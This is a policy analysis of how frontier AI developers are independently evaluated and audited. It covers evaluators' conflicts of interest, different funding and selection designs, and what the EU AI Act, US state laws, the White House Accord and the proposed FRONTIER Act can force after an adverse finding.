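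Gyges's harshest criticism is that Amodei likened METR to a bank regulator and METR did not correct him. METR had rejected an overstated description of its work before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement about its informal tests of GPT-4 and Claude, says that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its priority then was the science of testing, so that others could do the auditing. METR's role has grown since, and a new statement of what it can and cannot enforce would answer part of the complaint. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would cost little compared with the assessments.

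Other evaluators face the same pressure over access. In an online discussion of outside risk assessment, a commenter compared evaluators to someone whose sibling confides in them. If the listener reports a serious wrong, the sibling will stop confiding, but if the listener keeps quiet, they become complicit. Buck of Redwood Research, who wrote the original post, agreed that this tension was concerning but said Redwood mostly doesn't face it because it depends little on official relationships with developers. An evaluator with other work and other funders has less to lose if a developer cuts off its access.

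Evaluators could also discourage companies from shutting them out by giving poor marks wherever a company withholds evidence. But Buck notes that when the ratings project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, some Google DeepMind staff found the rating less credible. Evaluators would have to state whether a low mark meant bad security or missing evidence.

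### What the AEF-1 standard covers

Twelve research organisations have formed the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard sets conditions for independent evaluation. An evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. The company whose system is being tested must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially.

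Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It had no revenue from the companies themselves and has done no paid evaluations. The policy bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Given the donations, a sceptic could suspect it of being too hard on OpenAI or, in a later review, too soft on Anthropic.

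Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees a pattern across the Forum's members in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman does not accuse particular people of bad faith, but asks whether the public would trust evaluators with similar ties to oil or tobacco companies. METR's own policy uses much the same test: whether full disclosure of a conflict would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment".

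*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in the wording of AEF-1. The standard's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none about a job that ended last month, past consulting or a pending job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

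Another gap is that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose the competitor's stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. The public announcements do not indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

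One of Bak-Coleman's examples partly supports the standard. A member of the team that assessed Anthropic this autumn was in talks with the company about a job. The checklist missed this conflict, recording "No" for simultaneous employment, but METR disclosed it, as AEF-1's general duty to disclose seems to require. That disclosure is Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks. Such a disclosure gives readers reason to be careful, but they cannot tell from it how much to discount the findings.

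Brundage and colleagues would go further and require waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. Long waiting periods could exclude many of the people who know how frontier models are trained, because that knowledge is mostly inside the companies. The heart associations' rule suggests a compromise in which a former OpenAI engineer, for example, could explain to the team how OpenAI's monitoring works, while someone else decides how serious its failures are.

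### Accenture and the paid model

Anthropic, by contrast, pays its evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company, when announcing this, conceded that the money should come from a pool or from government, neither of which is yet available. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluations, and the wider firm earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI.

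Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture can probably meet this standard more easily than a small nonprofit. Even $1 billion from Anthropic over five years would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, which is roughly $70 billion a year. But Enron also provided less than 1% of the revenue of its auditor, Andersen. How far the evaluators and their managers depend on the contract matters more, as does whether a harsh finding would hurt Accenture's business of deploying Anthropic's models. Accenture could reduce the problem by paying its evaluators the same whether or not Anthropic renews, and by keeping staff who sell Claude-based services out of the reviews.

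### Four ways to arrange it

One party can choose a reviewer while another pays. Donors pay for METR's work, but Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. The table compares four combinations of who chooses and who pays.

| Design | Independence from the company | Expertise | Cost | Risk of political capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company picks and pays | Weakest, because the company can replace a critic | Good if the company wants it, since it can hire specialists quickly | Falls on the company, which also sets the budget | Low |
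| Companies pay into a pool | Better, but only if the companies don't choose the reviewer | Steady funding could train more evaluators | Shared among developers | Low if the pool is private |
| Government assigns a private reviewer | Strong if the company cannot refuse or dismiss the reviewer | Limited to the firms on the official list | Fees or taxes, plus staff to run the list and recheck the work | Moderate, because officials decide who is on the list |
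| Government examines | Strong, if the law guarantees access | Can use secret knowledge about weapons, but must compete with developers' salaries | High, though fees can cover it | Highest |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common AI Assessment Fund that frontier developers would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. The fund would be steadier than donations and could begin without a new law. But the industry would have a large say in setting it up, and each company might still pick its own reviewer. Unless the fee were compulsory, any one of five equal contributors could also remove a fifth of the budget by leaving, which is more than Washington Mutual's share of its regulator's income.

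If the government assigns reviewers, a company can no longer choose a lenient one. A lottery works best with many qualified firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can currently assess a frontier developer in depth, and their skills differ. An agency could keep separate lists for biology, security and misaligned AI, and draw from the relevant one. It would also need a rule excluding reviewers with ties to the company, because a random draw could otherwise create a conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act proposes licensing reviewers, which controls who may do the work but not who gets a particular job.

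Government examiners can go further because they can work with classified information and do not depend on the company for future contracts. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, for their ability to act autonomously, and for social effects such as manipulating people's beliefs. It is not fully independent of developers, because companies can still negotiate what it sees. Government examiners may also face pressure from ministers, who could tell them to be gentle if they want the country's AI industry to grow, or harsh if they are in a dispute with a particular company. The US government's decision in 2025 to refocus its testing centre on national security shows how quickly politicians can change what such a body looks for.

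A mixed design would reduce some of these weaknesses. Developers could pay a compulsory fee, a public body whose leaders serve fixed terms could assign private reviewers, and government specialists could handle the secret evidence on weapons. A second reviewer could recheck most assessments, and both reviewers could publish their ties to the company. This would cost more than the simplest form of any of the four designs and would need a law.

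Developers could try part of it now. Anthropic, for example, already works with several evaluators. It could let someone outside the company choose which qualified evaluator examines each claim, and give a second evaluator the same evidence to check. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but it would no longer know in advance which evaluator would examine a claim.

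## What the law requires and what a finding can force

An evaluator invited by a developer can recommend changes, but the developer decides whether to make them. A law can take that decision away from the developer, though most current rules on frontier AI do not. They require developers to publish their plans and report serious incidents, but rarely specify what happens when a reviewer finds a plan inadequate.

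The table shows how the main rules stood in early December 2026. The White House Accord is a set of voluntary promises, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| Rule and status | Who is covered | What is reviewed | Who reviews | What is published | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice; in force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Adequacy, largely against criteria the developer proposes | The EU's AI Office; outside evaluators in most cases under the Code | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk | Orders to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
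| California's SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in yearly revenue | The law requires no outside review | State officials enforce the law | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | The law requires no outside audit | State officials enforce the law | Safety framework | Penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation |
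| Illinois's SB 315; takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Compliance | An independent auditor, every year | Safety framework | State penalties of at most a few million dollars |
| White House Accord; signed in September 2026 | Six companies | Whether internal controls work | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No requirement | The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem |
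| FRONTIER Act; not yet law | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Compliance for large developers; adequacy as well for very large ones | An auditor for compliance; a licensed verifier for adequacy | A summary and a redacted report | Publication and a government file; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |

### Duties already in law

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of any rule now in force. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company with $50 billion in yearly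 revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

Developers that sign the Code of Practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still binds it. The AI Office starts from the developer's own criteria for acceptable risk, but it can object that they are too weak. No state official can do this under the three American state laws.

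California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if they break their commitments. A developer can avoid a future violation by weakening a commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The state has opened registration for developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* in June that the three state laws cap a developer's liability at $1 million to $3 million. Companies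 that spend billions of dollars on a model are likely to care more about the damage to their reputation.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), companies that train and release frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

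- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

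The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

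The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

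A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with almost anyone, because the accord does not define who counts as an auditor or what standard to apply. Anthropic and OpenAI might name evaluators they already work with. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that without rules, careful auditors lose work to careless ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits, and accreditation rules could favour established firms like theirs, but the Gujarat experiment showed that the risk they describe is real.

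The accord also does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. Government reviews of AI have been similarly private. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the voluntary framework under which federal agencies review frontier models. The framework supports an executive order of 2 June.

The task force could still add substance. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, it adopted its charter in October and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. But Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests the administration also wants it to hold back regulation.

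### How the FRONTIER Act would work

None of the three state laws requires an outsider to judge whether a developer's framework is good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require this for the largest companies. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to two House committees. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

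In the version before the U.S. House of Representatives, a company's duties depend on its size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a framework, follow it, and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

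A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private reviewer. King, who supports the bill, notes that a research venture could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid this duty because it has no revenue yet. King also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, even if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

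**Getting a licence.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An organisation applies by submitting a plan that covers its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe and check corrections, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary may license the organisation only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on these decisions.

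Once the first licence is issued, developers would then have up to a year to retain an IVO. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due at the end of June, and the duty to retain an IVO would start in mid-2028 at the earliest. The first report might not arrive until the end of 2028.

**The assessment.** The developer chooses a licensed IVO and must give it prompt access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The IVO examines internal use of models as well as released products, and must describe any limits on its access. At least every six months, it reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. So a company could not veto the report or keep a bad result from the government, which some companies could do under the agreements METR signed in 2026.

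If new information makes an earlier favourable finding wrong, the IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether another reviewer gets the same result.

**Corrective action.** When an IVO finds a weakness, it recommends a correction. The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO then has a week to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. It must also publish the main findings and a redacted copy of the assessment. If federal or state lawyers think the developer has removed too much, they can ask the Under Secretary to check the redactions against the full text.

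The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for a company that fails to answer, but no penalty if it answers that it will not make the change. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Those rules have not been written yet, and they would largely determine whether an adverse finding could force a developer to act.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO proves that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to document the problems they find. An IVO also loses its licence if it departs seriously from its plan, stops being independent or lets its methods become obsolete.

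**Emergency orders.** An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can demand a hearing where the Secretary must justify it. After that, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if the danger persists. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

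### One finding under three sets of rules

Suppose a company's framework promises to run a filter on all its public products to block requests for help with biological weapons, and to test the filter twice a year. The company does both. An outside reviewer finds a way of wording requests that gets one in ten past the filter. The quickest fix would also block many harmless biology questions and cost the company $40 million in sales over the six months until a better filter is ready. The company wants to wait for the better filter.

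Under the White House Accord, an auditor who finds that a control is not working reports it to a committee of the company's board. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the control, and may insist that it do so quickly. But if the directors accept the company's plan to wait, the accord gives the auditor no official to appeal to, and the public may never hear about the finding.

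In Illinois, the auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework. The company ran the filter and tested it, so it would pass. A conscientious auditor might still mention the weakness, but the state couldn't penalise the company because it had broken no promise. If the framework had promised that the filter would stop 99% of requests, the company would have broken that promise. Even then, a $3 million penalty would cost much less than the fix, and the company could promise less in its next framework.

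Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would send its finding to the company and the Under Secretary on, say, 1 March. By 15 March the company would answer that it will replace the filter in September, and by 22 March the IVO would reply that this is not enough. By 31 March the Under Secretary would have the exchange, and the public would have a report with the wording that gets past the filter redacted. Customers, journalists and members of Congress could then ask why the company is waiting.

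Unless the Under Secretary's rules make this correction mandatory, the company can keep selling the model until September. The Secretary of Commerce can intervene only if the danger is imminent, for instance if the IVO learns that a group is already using the gap to plan an attack. Even then, the bill provides only that the Secretary "may" act, so a Secretary who doubted the evidence or feared the economic cost could decline.

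If the company sold the same model in Europe, the Commission could require it to reduce the risk without waiting for an emergency. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, wants American officials to have more tools of this kind so they can press companies to close a gap early. It supports the bill but calls this change a priority.

### A market for regulators

The theory behind IVOs is that government is good at deciding what the public needs but is too slow, and has too few specialists, to work out how AI companies should provide it. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". Under their proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators, and each AI company has to buy the services of one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the outcome,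 and the government checks their results and revokes the licences of those that fail.

Letting regulators choose their own methods works best when officials can measure the outcome. For example, a government could cap injuries per million miles for self-driving cars, let one regulator rely on simulations and another on road tests, and then compare the crash records of the companies each oversaw. Companies under a lax regulator would soon show higher injury rates. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so a lenient reviewer could look as successful as a strict one for many years.

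The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their verifier, as Gujarat's old system let companies choose their auditors. Developers might therefore prefer the most lenient verifier, and verifiers might relax their standards to win business. King argues that competition will reward excellence, because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer may also not want one known for finding problems. The Act doesn't forbid a developer from replacing its verifier after a harsh report, though the rules could.

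The bill relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence to stop verifiers going easy on their clients. An invented example shows how this could fail. Suppose a verifier can earn an extra $5 million a year through leniency, and its licence is worth $100 million in future profit. If only a catastrophe would expose the leniency, and the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 a year, leniency costs the verifier an average of $100,000 a year, one-fiftieth of what it gains.

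Now suppose the Under Secretary has another verifier repeat one in five assessments, and each repeat has an even chance of exposing a lenient report. With two reports a year, the lenient verifier has a 19% chance of losing its licence:

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

The organisation would expect to lose $19 million, almost four times what it gains. The bill would allow this, because it lets the Under Secretary order repeat assessments and does not require a disaster before a licence is revoked. But it doesn't require repeat assessments, and an official might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations had one.

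Another objection is that the standard is vague. Fathom praises the bill for setting a single public standard for developers and verifiers, but two honest verifiers could weigh the same model's benefits and risks differently. The Under Secretary could narrow the difference by setting minimum requirements for assessments or refusing to license a plan with weak methods. Without those steps, a developer could choose both its reviewer and the interpretation that suited it.

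### What the bill would take away

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law this clause targets. If the bill passed in its current form before 2028, Illinois's first audit might never take place.

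The sponsors argue that companies need one clear standard. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters contrasts such a standard with "a fifty-state patchwork". Duplicate reports waste safety staff's time, but the three state laws are similar enough that a developer can satisfy much of each with the same framework.

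The sponsors have also narrowed the clause. Their discussion draft, released in June, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models in general, and King reports that more than 200 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision. The July bill lets states regulate how people use AI, protect children, and enforce general consumer, criminal and civil rights laws. Two critics of the draft welcomed the change. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, had called the draft "net-negative" but called the July bill the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. However, the bill's restriction on states has no end date, whereas the draft's would have expired after three years.

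The restriction would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year before they had to publish a federal framework or undergo their first federal audit. During that year, a company might argue that California could no longer require a framework and that federal law did not yet require one. This argument would depend partly on whether a court thought an existing state law imposed "new" obligations. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying the restriction until the federal duties begin.

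The bill would also constrain the federal government by making emergency orders the only way for officials to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. If it did so again and cited imminent catastrophic risk as the reason, the company could challenge the action in court. This would protect developers from improvised decisions, but the government would lose a tool that has worked quickly.

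Victims of a catastrophe involving an AI model could sue the licensed IVO that had assessed it only for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and the claim would fail if the IVO had followed the rules. Financial loss would not be enough, so a business that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO.

Supporters of immunity can argue that without it nobody would agree to review the riskiest models, because one lawsuit could bankrupt a small nonprofit. But with immunity, a careless verifier could lose its licence without having to pay damages. The sponsors' summary of the bill does not mention the immunity. A limit on damages, with compulsory insurance up to that limit, would keep some financial pressure on verifiers without exposing them to unlimited claims. The bill gives developers no immunity, but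 a developer that is sued could cite a favourable IVO report as evidence that it had been careful.

### Who sets the standard

Developers write most of the standards under all these rules. Under the state laws, companies are checked against their own frameworks. Under the accord, the six signatories meet to agree on standards and best practices among themselves. The EU, however, names the main risks and can reject criteria that are too weak.

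The FRONTIER Act divides the task among more parties. Congress would set the general test, developers would choose their own risk thresholds, IVOs would propose methods for judging them, and the Under Secretary would approve those methods. This gives IVOs unusual influence, since a private organisation's idea of a good safety test could decide whether a company passes.

The public has had its largest role in Europe, where it commented on drafts of the Code. The accord's four commitments give outsiders no part in setting standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone could comment on the Under Secretary's proposed rules. A patients' group could argue, for example, that verifiers should have to count delayed treatments among a safeguard's drawbacks. But no one affected by AI would have a seat on the body that licenses verifiers unless the Under Secretary put them on an expert panel. Officials could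 also ask a citizens' panel to recommend a limit on risk before writing the rules, though the bill doesn't require this.

### Employees, insurers and customers

A finding can also have consequences without a regulator. In the example of the weak filter, an engineer who thought the company was wrong to wait could report it. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they disclose a serious danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. Employees with other jobs may have to rely on general whistleblower law. Zweifel-Keegan lists whistleblower protection among the features of the June federal draft, but the July bill leaves it out. The July bill lets members of the public report an incident confidentially, but it does not stop an employer from punishing an employee who is found to have reported one.

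Insurers could put pressure on the company after a bad review. Suppose an insurer covers the company for $500 million of damage and thinks the weak filter raises the chance of a full claim from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 a year. Its expected cost rises from $500,000 to $2.5 million a year, and it could charge more or refuse cover until the company installed the quick fix. But a $2 million increase in the premium would not outweigh $40 million in lost sales, and an insurer has no reason to count losses above its policy limit. Refusing cover would be a stronger threat if customers or investors required the company to be insured.

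Large customers may have the most influence. A hospital network or a bank could refuse to sign a contract until it had seen the full review, and the threat of losing a few such contracts could make the quick fix cheaper. States could set the same condition when they buy AI systems, because the FRONTIER Act would leave them free to set terms for their own governments' purchases. Illinois might lose its power to require audits of every large developer, but it could still require one from any company that wanted to sell to the state.
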